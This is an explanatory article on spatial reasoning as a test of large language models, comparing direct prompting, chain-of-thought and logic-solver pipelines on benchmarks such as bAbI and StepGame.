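# Spatial reasoning as a test of large language models, compared with neuro-symbolic methods

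## What a spatial question in text asks, and three ways to answer it

Spatial reasoning in text means working out from sentences alone where things are relative to one another. Researchers use it to test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because it requires a fair amount of careful inference but almost no knowledge of the world. Between 2022 and 2024, models did badly on questions that needed several steps, while systems that left the inference to a logic program got nearly everything right on the same tests. Newer models have closed some of that gap, and researchers still disagree about what the gap showed.

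A typical question is "B is to the right of A. C is above B. D is to the upper left of C. Where is D in relation to A?"

No sentence mentions A and D together, so the answer requires combining all three sentences. The easy way is to draw the objects on a grid, with A at (0,0), x growing to the right and y growing upward. Each relation is a move of one square, or one square on each axis if the relation is diagonal. This puts B at (1,0), C at (1,1) and D at (0,2), so D is directly above A.

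The three sentences make up the *story*. Each gives a *spatial relation*, a qualitative description of where one thing is relative to another, such as "left of" or "inside", without a distance. *Composition* means inferring how A relates to C from how A relates to B and how B relates to C. Each relation in the chain linking the two things in the question counts as one *hop*, so this is a three-hop question, or k = 3.

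### The unstated rule

"Above" is the only possible answer if every move has the same length, as on a grid, but the story never says so, and ordinary speech has no such rule. Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024), in *Reframing Spatial Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*, point out that "A is east of B" means only that A has the larger x-coordinate, and leaves the distance and the exact angle open. On that looser reading, B could be ten metres to the right of A and D only one metre to the left of C, which would put D to the upper right of A.

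This can distort scores. For the doctoral thesis *Benchmarking and Enhancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Li (2025) gave yes-or-no questions of this kind to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, without mentioning the grid. In one story, a red sphere is above a yellow square and a triangle is to the left of the square. Asked whether the triangle is below the sphere, the model replied that it had too little information, but the official answer is yes. It scored 40% on 632 distinct questions. The score rose to 63% when Li counted every "don't know" as a "no", and to 62% when the model was told to answer yes or no. Much of the apparent failure therefore came from a convention the model hadn't been told about, but even the higher scores were not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

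### The separate jobs inside one question

A reader has to get several things right that the drawing doesn't show. One is to read each sentence as a relation, which is harder than the example suggests. "C is directly north east of D" and "C is above D at 2 o'clock" should both be read as "upper right". Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023), in *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning*, found that GPT-3, an OpenAI model first released in 2020, handled most such wordings after seeing a few examples. It failed on clock-face directions until they listed which direction each hour meant.

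Some relations then have to be reversed. If the third sentence were "C is to the lower right of D", D would still be at (0,2), but the reader would have to reverse the relation to place it. Rajpal, Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2026), in *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations*, write the rule as an equivalence in which right(A,B) holds exactly when left(B,A) does. Even a one-hop question can require this. In an example from Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024), in *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models*, J is diagonally above B to the right, and the question may be where J is relative to B or where B is relative to J.

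The sentences in the example are in a convenient order. Benchmarks usually shuffle them, and many add *distractors* (also called noise), which are sentences irrelevant to the answer. The reader must then find the chain A–B–C–D before composing the relations.

Composition is addition, as in (1,0) + (0,1) + (−1,1) = (0,2), but one has to keep track of the numbers and not just the direction names. Going right and then up leads to (1,1), and going right twice and then up leads to (2,1). Both positions are "upper right" of the start. After one more step to the left, the first path ends on (0,1), directly above the start, and the second on (1,1), still to the upper right. Someone who noted only "upper right" before that step cannot tell these two cases apart.

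The last step is to turn the final coordinates back into a word. *DecompSR* (McPheat, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) spells out the usual convention for its own benchmark: two points on the same horizontal or vertical line get a plain direction, and any other pair gets the name of a quadrant. So (0,2) is "above", while (−1,7) is "upper left" even though it is nearly straight up.

### Answer, write it out, or translate

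A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to generate more text. The text it responds to is the *prompt*. The simplest way to test a model is to put the story and the question in the prompt and have it answer immediately with the single word "above". A *zero-shot* prompt contains only the task, and a *few-shot* prompt also contains some solved examples. In both cases, the network must do all the reading, chaining and adding internally before it produces that word.

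Alternatively, the model writes out its steps before answering, such as "B is at (1,0), C is at (1,1)". Researchers call these steps a *chain-of-thought*. At first they had to ask for one in the prompt or show examples of it. Developers have since trained *reasoning models*, which write a long chain-of-thought before answering without being asked. Writing the steps down lets the model work from an earlier result instead of recomputing it, but it doesn't help every model. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions about household scenes with and without a request for steps. On questions that involve a change of viewpoint, the request raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 32 percentage points and lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, by 16.

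The third way takes the inference away from the model altogether. The model only translates the sentences into formal statements, a job known in the literature as semantic parsing. A *solver*, a program that derives the consequences of formal statements by fixed rules, does the rest. In a notation close to the one Yang and colleagues used with GPT-3, the example becomes:

```
is(b, right, a).
is(c, top, b).
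is(d, top_left, c).
query(d, a).
```

Their solver works in *answer set programming* (ASP), a logic programming language in which the user writes facts and rules and the solver computes what follows. A short table lists the offset for each direction, such as (−1,0) for "left". The main rule adds a relation's offset to the location of one object to get the location of the next. For the query above, the program fixes A at (0,0) and applies the rule three times to reach (0,2). It then checks whether each coordinate is negative, zero or positive, and returns "top".

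Such a combination is a *neuro-symbolic system*. The name joins two traditions described in a survey by Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025), *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*. Symbolic AI, the foundation of research before the 1990s, manipulates symbols by explicit rules and handles messy input badly. Neural networks learn from data and handle messy input much better, but according to the survey, even small inaccuracies at each step can grow over a long series of steps.

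That last point matters for long chains because errors accumulate. If a model gets each hop right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets all three hops right 86% of the time, but all ten only 60% of the time. In practice, two mistakes can cancel out, and a model may notice one and go back, but accuracy should still fall as chains get longer. A solver doesn't make these mistakes when it combines relations, but the translation can still go wrong, with more chances for error in a longer story. At 99% accuracy per sentence, ten sentences are all translated correctly about 90% of the time.

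The comparison is also somewhat unfair to a model working alone, because a person wrote the solver's rules, including the convention that every move is one square long. The model has to guess that convention unless the prompt states it. When a solver pipeline beats a model working alone, some of the margin therefore comes from what the programmer supplied.

### Why researchers use such artificial questions

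People can place four letters on a grid without a computer, but the task is useful as a test because the right answer is certain. Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, generated their test questions from a small simulated world, which always supplied the true answer. They kept answers to a word or a short list so that they could mark each one right or wrong. They wanted each task to isolate one skill, because a failure on a school science exam, for example, could have many causes.

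The second attraction is control over difficulty. Adding a sentence to the chain makes a question one hop longer without changing anything else about it, which is hard to do with questions people write by hand.

Generating questions also helps with contamination, the problem that test items may have appeared in the text a model learned from, because a generator can keep producing new ones. Before any variation in wording, the *StepGame* generator can produce 10,400 distinct questions with one relation and more than 23 million with two (Shi, Zhang and Lipani, 2022). The paper's formula gives about 53 billion with three. A freshly generated question rules out a memorised answer, at least for longer chains, but the model may still have trained on thousands of others in the same format.

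Fixed distances and angles make the task less realistic. Li and colleagues object that they oversimplify it and miss the ambiguity of real spatial descriptions. The simplification is acceptable for measuring how well a system composes relations, but the results are a poor basis for claims about how a robot would handle spoken directions.

### bAbI task 17 and StepGame

Two benchmarks appear often in this literature. The older is bAbI, a set of 20 small tasks that Weston and colleagues built at Facebook in 2015. Task 17 covers relative position. In one of its questions, a triangle is to the right of a blue square, a red square is on top of the blue square, and the model must decide whether the red square is to the left of the triangle. With the blue square at (0,0), the triangle is at (1,0) and the red square is at (0,1). Only the x-coordinates matter for left and right, and the red square's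 is smaller, so the answer is yes. In the usual version of the task, as Li describes it, three coloured shapes are on a five-by-five grid, two sentences place them using "left", "right", "above" and "below", and eight yes-or-no questions follow, many of them duplicates.

By 2022, neural networks trained for task 17 scored between 97% and nearly 100% on it. Shi and colleagues attributed these scores to the test rather than to the networks' ability to reason. About 23% of the test items also appeared in the training data, the wording hardly varied, and no question required reasoning over more than two sentences.

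StepGame was their replacement. It has eight directions (four basic directions and four diagonals) and a ninth answer, "overlap", for two things on the same square. If "E is to the left of B" is added to the story above, E overlaps with A. For each k from 1 to 10, the generator links k+1 letters in a chain of k relations and turns each relation into a sentence using a template that crowdworkers wrote. It then shuffles the sentences and picks two letters at random for the question. Some of the templates expressed the wrong relation, and later work corrected them.

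The clean version has only the k sentences, while the noisy version adds several kinds of distractors. "E is to the left of B" would add a branch to the main chain that does not help answer the question. "F is below G" would be unconnected to the chain. A generator can also add a detour between two letters already in the chain, such as "H is above A" and "D is above H". These sentences are consistent with the rest and give a second route to the answer, in this case a shorter one, so noise does not always make a question harder.

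Shi and colleagues trained six networks on clean stories of up to five relations from the new test, then tested them on noisy ones. Their own design did best, but its accuracy fell from 86% at k = 1 to 21% at k = 10. The weakest fell to about 11%, the rate expected from guessing among nine answers. These were small specialised networks, not large language models, but later researchers looked for the same decline in accuracy as k increased.

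That curve is easy to misread, because StepGame's k counts all the relations in the chain, not just the ones needed to answer the question. Each question asks about two letters picked at random, and these are often close together even in a long chain. Li calculated that at k = 10 the average test question takes 4.03 steps, and fewer than 2% take all ten. A "10-hop" score on StepGame therefore mostly measures how well a model finds about four relevant sentences in a shuffled list of ten and combines them. McPheat and colleagues later built their generator so that k is exactly the number of relations the answer requires.

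Spatial questions cover more than directions on a grid. *QSTRBench* (2026) observes that everyday language conveys space through prepositions such as "in", "under", "part of" and "touching". Formal calculi of regions and intervals can handle many of these. *MultihopSpatial* (2026) contains 4,500 similar questions about images, split evenly between one, two and three hops. A model can fail those by misreading the image before it starts to reason, so image tests are a weaker guide to composition. Text avoids that problem, and McPheat and colleagues note that it is also the main thing language models learn from.

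## Prompts that make a model write out its steps

In 2022 two teams showed that a language model could go from failing most multi-step problems to solving most of them if the prompt got it to write out its working first. Their models are long out of date, and neither team tested a story like the one about A, B, C and D. But researchers soon tried the technique on StepGame, and the reason it works helps show which part of a spatial question is hard.

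### Eight worked examples, or one sentence

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google (2022) changed only the solved examples in a few-shot prompt. An ordinary example gives only a question and its answer, such as how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with five and buys two cans of three (11). Their examples also included the working, in which two cans of three make six balls and 5 + 6 = 11. They wrote eight examples like this by hand and put them before each new question. For a spatial story, an equivalent example gives the coordinates of each letter in turn before naming the direction.

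They tried this on five families of models. The largest, Google's PaLM, had 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, and the usual measure of its size). The main test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. They also made up two toy tasks. In "last letters", the model joins the final letters of the words in a name, so "Amy Brown" gives "yn". In "coin flip", a coin starts heads up, several people flip it or leave it alone, and the model must answer whether it is still heads up.

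A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got much of the same effect without any examples in the prompt. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write out its steps. To get a final answer from this text, they sent a second prompt containing the question, the model's steps and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". They took the first part of the reply that fitted the required format as the answer.

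| Task | Model | Without steps | With steps | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | PaLM 540B | 17.9% | 56.9% | Wei and colleagues, few-shot |
| GSM8K | GPT-3 175B | 15.6% | 46.9% | Wei and colleagues, few-shot |
| Last letters, 2 words | LaMDA 137B | 5.8% | 77.5% | Wei and colleagues, few-shot |
| Coin flip, 2 people | LaMDA 137B | 49.0% | 99.6% | Wei and colleagues, few-shot |
| GSM8K | GPT-3 175B | 10.4% | 40.7% | Kojima and colleagues, zero-shot |
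| Last letters, 4 words | GPT-3 175B | 0.2% | 57.6% | Kojima and colleagues, zero-shot |
| Coin flip, 4 people | GPT-3 175B | 53.8% | 87.8% | Kojima and colleagues, zero-shot |
| Three shuffled objects | GPT-3 175B | 31.3% | 52.4% | Kojima and colleagues, zero-shot |

Both teams used the same version of GPT-3, so the GSM8K rows are roughly comparable. One generic sentence produced most of the improvement that eight handwritten solutions did. The shuffled objects task is the closest of these to a spatial story. The model reads who holds what at the start, then a series of swaps, and must work out where an object ended up. GPT-3 did no better than guessing among three options until it wrote out steps, and even then it got almost half of the questions wrong.

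The exact wording mattered a lot. Kojima and colleagues tested 16 added sentences on MultiArith, another set of maths problems, where GPT-3 scored 17.7% without one. "Let's think step by step" raised the score to 78.7%, the shorter "Let's think" raised it to only 57.5%, and "Abrakadabra!" lowered it to 15.5%. Scores also depended on who wrote the worked examples. On the coin-flip task, LaMDA scored 99.6%, 77.5% and 71.4% with examples written by three different Google authors.

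Longer problems also remained harder. After seeing worked examples with two-word names only, PaLM got 94.8% of three-word names right and 63.0% of four-word names. This is a clear improvement, since it got almost none of either right without written steps. But the drop from three words to four resembles the drop on StepGame as k increases.

### Large models only

Prompting smaller models to write out their steps didn't improve their accuracy and sometimes lowered it. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 4.0% to 2.4% for a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and from 3.2% to 1.6% for an 8-billion-parameter LaMDA. The small models wrote fluent steps that didn't follow from one another. Gains appeared at around 100 billion parameters, so Wei and colleagues called the ability emergent, a label that researchers have argued about ever since.

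That threshold applied to the models of 2022. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the necessary size keeps shrinking as developers fine-tune models to write such steps. But some recent models are still too small to benefit, such as the small Qwen model that did worse with steps on questions about household scenes.

The effect also depended on how many operations a problem takes. On single-operation problems, prompting GPT-3 to write out its steps lowered its score slightly, from 90.9% to 88.8%. On MultiArith, where each problem takes several operations, the same prompt raised its score from 33.8% to 91.7%.

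The gain came from steps that had content and came before the answer. To test whether the steps merely give the network more time, the Google team had models write a row of dots before the answer, one for each character in the equation that would solve the problem. LaMDA scored 6.4% on GSM8K this way, against 6.5% with no steps and 14.3% with real ones. It scored 6.1% when it wrote the reasoning after the answer, which is evidence against the idea that the worked examples help only by activating relevant knowledge in the model.

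### What a written step adds

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all of these models are *transformers*, networks that pass every token through the same fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all tokens in parallel, but only after the layer below it has finished. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps the network can do in sequence before it produces the next token, and this limit stays the same however long the story is.

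Each token the model writes joins the input and goes through the stack with the rest, so later steps can use earlier results. A row of dots contains no earlier results, which is probably why the dots didn't help.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that writing out steps lets a transformer do more serial computation. Without written tokens, the network's depth limits the number of serial steps it can do, and writing T tokens raises that limit to T. More exactly, a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision that writes T tokens can compute anything that a circuit with T logic gates can, provided the size of the transformer's internal vectors grows with the logarithm of the input length.

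Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much power different amounts of writing add. Here n is the length of the input:

| Written tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | At most the problems in L, which need only logarithmic memory |
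| About n | Among other things, everything a finite-state machine can |
| About n² | Among other things, whether one-way links connect two points in a network |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The lower bounds in the table assume a slightly modified transformer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) supports the top row, reporting that essentially all known results still tend to put transformers without written steps inside TC⁰. But this upper bound limits them only if harder problems lie outside TC⁰, which complexity theorists widely believe but have not proved.

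None of these authors discusses spatial stories, so what follows is an inference from their results. One might expect the adding of offsets to be the serial part, since it is the part that people do step by step. It isn't. The order of addition makes no difference, so a network can count all the "rights", subtract all the "lefts" and do the same for the vertical axis, in parallel. Li and colleagues use a close relative, addition modulo a fixed number, as their example of a task that needs no written steps. (This assumes that the network's numerical precision grows a little with the length of the input.)

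The hard part is knowing what to add. Suppose a shuffled story contains "F is to the left of G". This sentence contributes −1 to the horizontal total if the path from one letter in the question to the other runs from G to F, +1 if it runs from F to G, and 0 if the path doesn't use this link. The reader can't tell which from the sentence alone and has to follow the links from letter to letter, using each one to find the next.

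Following links is a connectivity problem, and Merrill and Sabharwal give connectivity as a standard example of what a transformer can't solve at scale without writing out steps. Their theorem is about one-way links, whereas a spatial relation can be read in both directions. The two-way problem is easier because it needs only logarithmic memory, but theorists believe it also lies outside TC⁰. If they are right, no fixed-depth transformer can order a shuffled chain of unlimited length without writing out steps.

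The theorems assume unlimited length, but StepGame stops at ten relations. A network could join neighbouring links into pairs, then pairs into fours, and cover ten links in four rounds, which is well within the depth of a large model. So the theorems don't explain why a particular model fails at k = 10. They concern what a network could compute with some setting of its parameters, and training may not have produced that setting.

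Experiments point the same way, at least for small networks trained from scratch. Li and colleagues trained transformers on modular addition and on three tasks that theorists believe to be serial. One of these was composing permutations, which amounts to tracking shuffled objects and is believed to be serial for five or more objects but not for three. Shallow networks managed the serial tasks when they wrote out steps, but without steps, networks needed many layers or failed.

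### Which tasks benefit

If written steps help by recording intermediate results, they should help most on problems that need intermediate results. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *To CoT or not to CoT?* by reviewing 4,642 papers from three conferences. Of these, 110 compared chain-of-thought with direct answers, giving 1,218 comparisons. Chain-of-thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose from 56.1% to 56.8%.

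Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. Models gained up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and almost nothing on commonsense questions. On MMLU, an exam covering many school and university subjects, up to 95% of the total gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the response.

Chain-of-thought seems to help with spatial stories. One of its larger gains outside mathematics and logic was on a collection that includes *Navigate*, in which the model reads walking instructions and works out where they lead. Sprague and colleagues point out that this task, though called spatial, depends mostly on counting steps. Multi-hop questions don't always benefit, however. Chain-of-thought gave no overall improvement on MuSiQue, whose questions require the reader to chain facts from several passages but leave little to calculate once those facts are found.

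Sprague and colleagues also compared written steps with a solver. The model first turned each problem into a plan, meaning a Python program for mathematics or a set of logical statements for logic. It then answered straight from the plan, worked through the plan in writing, or passed it to a Python interpreter or an automated theorem prover. Working through the plan in writing helped much more than just having one. The external tool beat both in most settings, even though a plan it couldn't read counted as wrong, or as a random guess on multiple-choice questions. They conclude that chain-of-thought is "a poor (but universal) approximation to such solvers", which seems fair for 2024 models. Spatial researchers had already tried the same division of labour with answer set programming, with the model translating the problem and the solver working out the answer.

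The "direct" answers against which all these gains are measured may not be direct. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) looked at 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them nothing stopped the model from writing out its reasoning. They then told 29 open models to show no working under any circumstances. A third of the answers to the maths questions in this test still ran past 16 tokens, and in a related sample most of the long maths answers contained reasoning.

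To make models answer without writing out steps, Ariel and colleagues started each answer for the model and cut the output off after 16 tokens. On competition mathematics, chain-of-thought raised the score of Qwen4-Max, the most accurate model they tested, by 2.7 points over direct answers they only asked for and by 16.0 points over direct answers they forced. A recent model that seems to gain little from chain-of-thought may therefore have written out its steps even when asked for only the answer. Sprague and colleagues checked that answers came early in their direct-answer runs, so this problem is less likely to affect their experiments than the 110 papers they surveyed.

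### Pictures are different

Asking a model to write out its steps can make it less accurate on spatial questions about images. Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) tested seventeen models on thirteen benchmarks of this kind in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, and report that asking for steps lowered accuracy by 3% on average. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that handles both images and text, fell from 62.7% to 59.7%. The study also included eight versions of this model with extra training to reason about images, and seven of them scored below the original.

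The title overstates the effect. Six of the eight specially trained models did better without steps, but by less than two points each. The scores of OpenAI's models changed by about a point at most, and some rose while others fell. For example, GPT-4o gained 0.5 points from writing steps and GPT-5 lost 0.65. It is safer to say that writing steps gave no reliable benefit than that it consistently hurt scores.

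In another experiment, the researchers replaced every image with a plain grey one and added the option "Cannot determine from the image", which was now always the correct answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 76.4% of the time when it answered directly and 43.4% when it wrote steps first. The eight trained models chose it between 5.6% and 47.7% of the time. When asked where a cave was in relation to some trees, one of them described the cave entrance at the bottom of the blank image, gave coordinates for it and answered "below".

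So these models can confidently describe a spatial scene based on what is usual in photographs. Kancheti and colleagues think this explains the lower scores. That is plausible, but a blank image is an unusual input, and the test doesn't show how often the models invent details when there is something to see. The problem shouldn't appear in the same form in StepGame, because the model can copy each fact exactly from the story into its written steps.

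### From prompting to training

Reasoning models don't need the prompts of 2022 to write out their steps. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025) made these models well known. They are trained mainly by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes successful attempts more likely without anyone having to write the steps for the model.

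Vision-R1, one of the image models above, is a typical small example. According to Kancheti and colleagues, its developers first trained it to imitate about 200,000 written solutions, then applied reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematical problems, with groups of up to 16 attempts at each. They raised the limit on an attempt's length from about 4,000 tokens in the first stage to 16,000 by the last. This training had little to do with looking at pictures, which may partly explain why the model scored 58.9% on the spatial benchmarks, below the model it started from.

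*Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models, which are trained this way, gained only marginally from an instruction to think step by step and took 20–80% longer to answer. Models without such training still improved modestly on average, though their answers became more variable.

The wording of a prompt still matters, because many reasoning models vary how long they work on a question and can misjudge how long it needs. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, describes asking ChatGPT-5 to count references. The model gave a wrong answer in less than five seconds, but in a fresh conversation it took about 400 seconds and got the count right. The guide recommends telling such models to think hard. This is one anecdote, but it fits the idea that the amount of written work matters more than the phrase that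 prompts it.

How much working a model should write out is also open to dispute. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) describes a prompt that makes reasoning models skip their long working. With this prompt, the models did as well or better on pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right, and the advantage appeared as k grew. That is useful when a program can pick out the correct attempt, but someone who asks once where D is gets only one attempt.

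Comparing a model's performance on spatial benchmarks with and without written steps is becoming hard. Ariel and colleagues report that reasoning can no longer be switched off in the flagship models of three leading developers. To test one of these models on a ten-relation story without written steps, a researcher can only ask for the answer alone, or write the start of the answer for it, and then check how much the model wrote.

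## GPT-3 as translator for a logic solver

In *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming* (2023), Yang and colleagues used GPT-3 only as a translator and left the inference to an ASP program. They tested this pipeline on bAbI, StepGame and several other benchmarks, and compared it with prompting GPT-3 to answer by itself.

### From a sentence to a fact

The translation prompt for StepGame has a few lines of instructions and 13 solved examples. The instructions list the permitted relation names and explain clock and compass wordings, such as 4 o'clock for "down_right" and north for "top". One example is a question, and the other 12 are statements in crowdworkers' odd phrasing. For instance, "V is over there with T above" becomes `top("T", "V")`, where the upper object goes first even though it comes last in the sentence.

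Suppose the third sentence of the story about A, B, C and D is "C is over there, and D is above it to the left". GPT-3 gets the instructions, the examples and only this sentence of the story, and should write `top_left("D", "C")`. This is an *atomic fact*, a single relation with the names of the things it relates. GPT-3 uses the same prompt to translate the question into `query("D", "A")`.

Yang and colleagues had GPT-3 translate each sentence of a story separately. This was much more accurate than asking for all the facts of a story at once, which always left some missing or wrong. Stories with distractors grow from four sentences at k = 1 to about twenty at k = 10, so a longer story needs more translations, but each one is no harder than in a short story.

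Translating each sentence separately only works because StepGame's sentences don't depend on one another. In two of the bAbI tasks, a sentence can say that "she" went to the bedroom, and only the previous sentence makes clear who that is. For those tasks, GPT-3 had to receive the whole story at once.

### From facts to an answer

The facts go to clingo, a widely used ASP solver, along with a short program. It contains the table of offsets, a line that puts the second thing in the query at (0,0), and two rules that do most of the work. Slightly simplified and with clearer variable names, they are:

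```
location(New, X+Dx, Y+Dy) :-
    location(Old, X, Y), is(New, Dir, Old), offset(Dir, Dx, Dy).

answer(Dir) :-
    query(Thing, _), location(Thing, X, Y), offset(Dir, Sx, Sy),
    Sx=-1 : X<0;  Sx=0 : X=0;  Sx=1 : X>0;
    Sy=-1 : Y<0;  Sy=0 : Y=0;  Sy=1 : Y>0.
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and capitalised names are variables. The location rule says that if Old is at (X,Y) and New is in direction Dir from Old, then New is at (X,Y) plus the offset for Dir. (A helper rule has already rewritten `top_left("D", "C")` as `is("D", top_left, "C")`.) In the example, the solver uses the location rule three times:

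| Fact | Location already known | Offset | New location |
|---|---|---|---|
| `is("B", right, "A")` | A at (0,0) | (1,0) | B at (1,0) |
| `is("C", top, "B")` | B at (1,0) | (0,1) | C at (1,1) |
| `is("D", top_left, "C")` | C at (1,1) | (−1,1) | D at (0,2) |

The answer rule then selects a direction whose offset has the same signs as D's coordinates. The condition `Sx=-1 : X<0` means Sx must be −1 if X is negative, and the other conditions work the same way. Here X is 0, so Sx must be 0. Y is 2, so Sy must be 1. Only "top" has the offset (0,1), so the answer is "top".

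One more rule reverses relations where necessary, by finding the direction with the opposite offset.

### Why longer chains don't hurt the solver

A solver applies a rule wherever its conditions hold and stops when it can derive nothing new, so the order of the sentences makes no difference. It works outwards from A and locates everything it can reach, without first having to pick out the chain from A to D.

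This also keeps distractors from changing the answer. "E is to the left of B" gives E a location that the answer rule never uses. "F is below G" gives neither letter a location, because nothing connects them to A. A detour through H, with H above A and D above H, puts D at (0,2) again. Each step adds whole numbers by a fixed rule, so later steps are as reliable as earlier ones.

Yang and colleagues restricted coordinates to between −100 and 100, because contradictory facts could otherwise keep the solver running forever. If GPT-3 misread the detour and wrote that D is to the right of H, D would be at (0,2) by one route and at (1,1) by the other. No rule forbids a letter from being in two places, so the solver would keep going round the loop, shifting every letter by another square each time, until it reached the edge of the grid. It would end up with five different directions for D.

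In that case the contradiction at least reveals the error. Without the detour, a mistranslated fact on the path from A to D would usually produce a single wrong answer and no contradiction, because the solver ensures only that its answer follows from the facts it was given.

### Results on bAbI

Yang and colleagues tested text-davinci-003, a late version of GPT-3, on the 20 bAbI tasks, with 1,000 questions per task. Few-shot prompting got 80.34% right on average and chain-of-thought prompting 86.18%. The pipeline with ASP got 99.99%, or about two wrong answers in 20,000.

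Prompting scored well below its average on the two spatial tasks. On task 17, the yes-or-no questions about coloured shapes, few-shot prompting scored 66% and chain-of-thought only about 70%, where guessing would score 50%. Path finding (task 19) gives the relative positions of rooms and asks for the moves from one to another. Few-shot prompting scored 21% on it, and chain-of-thought scored under 30%. The pipeline solved both tasks completely.

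Path finding needs more than the location rule, because the solver has to search for a route, a kind of task ASP was designed for. The program allows at most one move per time step, rejects any plan that doesn't reach the goal, and selects the plan that gets there soonest.

Specialised networks had already achieved near-perfect scores on path finding, but Shi and colleagues found that 80.2% of its test items, when reduced to the question and the sentences needed to answer it, also appeared in the training set. The pipeline used only the few training examples in its prompts. Running it on bAbI cost $41 in GPT-3 fees, compared with $190 for few-shot prompting and $280 for chain-of-thought, probably because bAbI repeats many sentences and the pipeline can reuse saved translations.

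### Results on StepGame

The gap between the two approaches was wider on StepGame, the harder test. Few-shot prompting got little more than half of the one-hop questions right, and about a third or fewer of those with three or more hops. Chain-of-thought prompting improved accuracy on short chains but lowered it on long ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that a long chain of thought offers more chances to make a mistake. The pipeline scored between 88.3% and 93.8% at every number of hops, with 92.6% at one hop and 88.3% at ten.

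Two of the longer settings give an idea of the distances involved:

| System | k = 6 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Relation Network, trained on StepGame | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| TP-MANN, a network designed for StepGame | 28.5% | 22.5% |
| SynSup, first trained on other synthetic spatial text | 63.4% | 48.4% |
| GPT-3, few-shot | 29.0% | 34.0% |
| GPT-3 with ASP | 91.6% | 89.0% |

The Relation Network had already fallen to 11.5%, about the rate for guessing, by k = 5, the longest chain it was trained on. GPT-3 seems to improve between k = 6 and k = 9, but this is almost certainly noise. Yang and colleagues gave the prompted model only 100 questions at each k, so its scores have a margin of error of about nine points. The pipeline answered 1,000 at each k. The pipeline used an older version of GPT-3, text-davinci-002, than the prompted model did, so a better language model can't explain its lead.

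To find out why an exact solver missed a tenth of the questions, Yang and colleagues checked the first 100 stories at each k by hand. The pipeline disagreed with the official answer in 108 of the 1,000 cases, and in 107 of those the official answer was wrong. In the remaining case, GPT-3 mistranslated a position "between 2 and 3" on a clock face as "right" instead of "top_right". When Li and colleagues removed the faulty sentences and ran the pipeline again, its score rose to almost 100%.

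The faulty labels also distort the comparison with SynSup, which beat the pipeline at k = 1, 2 and 3. SynSup was trained on stories with the same errors and, according to Yang and colleagues, learned to reproduce them.

The pipeline still needs an accurate translator. With the same rules but text-curie-001, a smaller and cheaper GPT-3 model, as translator, it did much worse, scoring between 42% and 67% on Li and colleagues' corrected stories. When they gave 200 StepGame sentences to several models, curie mistranslated 119 of them and text-davinci-003 mistranslated two.

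Prompting has improved a great deal since then, but accuracy still falls with k. Rajpal and colleagues report that GPT-5.1, answering from the text alone, got 99% of StepGame questions right at k = 1 and 58% at k = 10.

### Who supplied the geometry

The objection that a person wrote the solver's rules applies to more than the one-square convention, because the programmers also knew that the answer depends only on the signs of the final coordinates. Li and colleagues make the related point that the rules are tailored to StepGame and the language model does none of the spatial reasoning.

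In task 17, "left of" means exactly one square to the left in a story but anywhere to the left, at any height, in the question, so the program has a separate rule for each. In StepGame, something one square to the left and one above counts as "top_left", and "left" would be wrong. A competent reader could easily choose the wrong convention in either test, but the programmers wrote the right one into each program.

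Li and colleagues gave the models the same spatial information as the solver in a chain-of-thought prompt. The prompt puts the starting letter at (0,0), gives an offset for each direction, and shows how to add the offsets link by link. On corrected ten-relation stories without distractors, it raised text-davinci-003's accuracy from 22% to 32% and GPT-4's from 25% to 65%. The GPT-4 figures come from only 20 questions, and the prompt also taught a procedure for finding the next link, so the gains can't be attributed to the geometry alone. Still, being given the rules of the grid was not enough for either model to match the solver.

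Yang and colleagues answer that the rules are reusable and need no training. They organised the rules into *modules*, each a file of rules about one subject. They used the module containing the offsets and the location rule for StepGame and three bAbI tasks, and another module, about actions and their effects over time, for many more. The pipeline needed 13 translated sentences and a page of rules, whereas the networks in Shi and colleagues' experiment trained on 10,000 stories for each k from 1 to 5.

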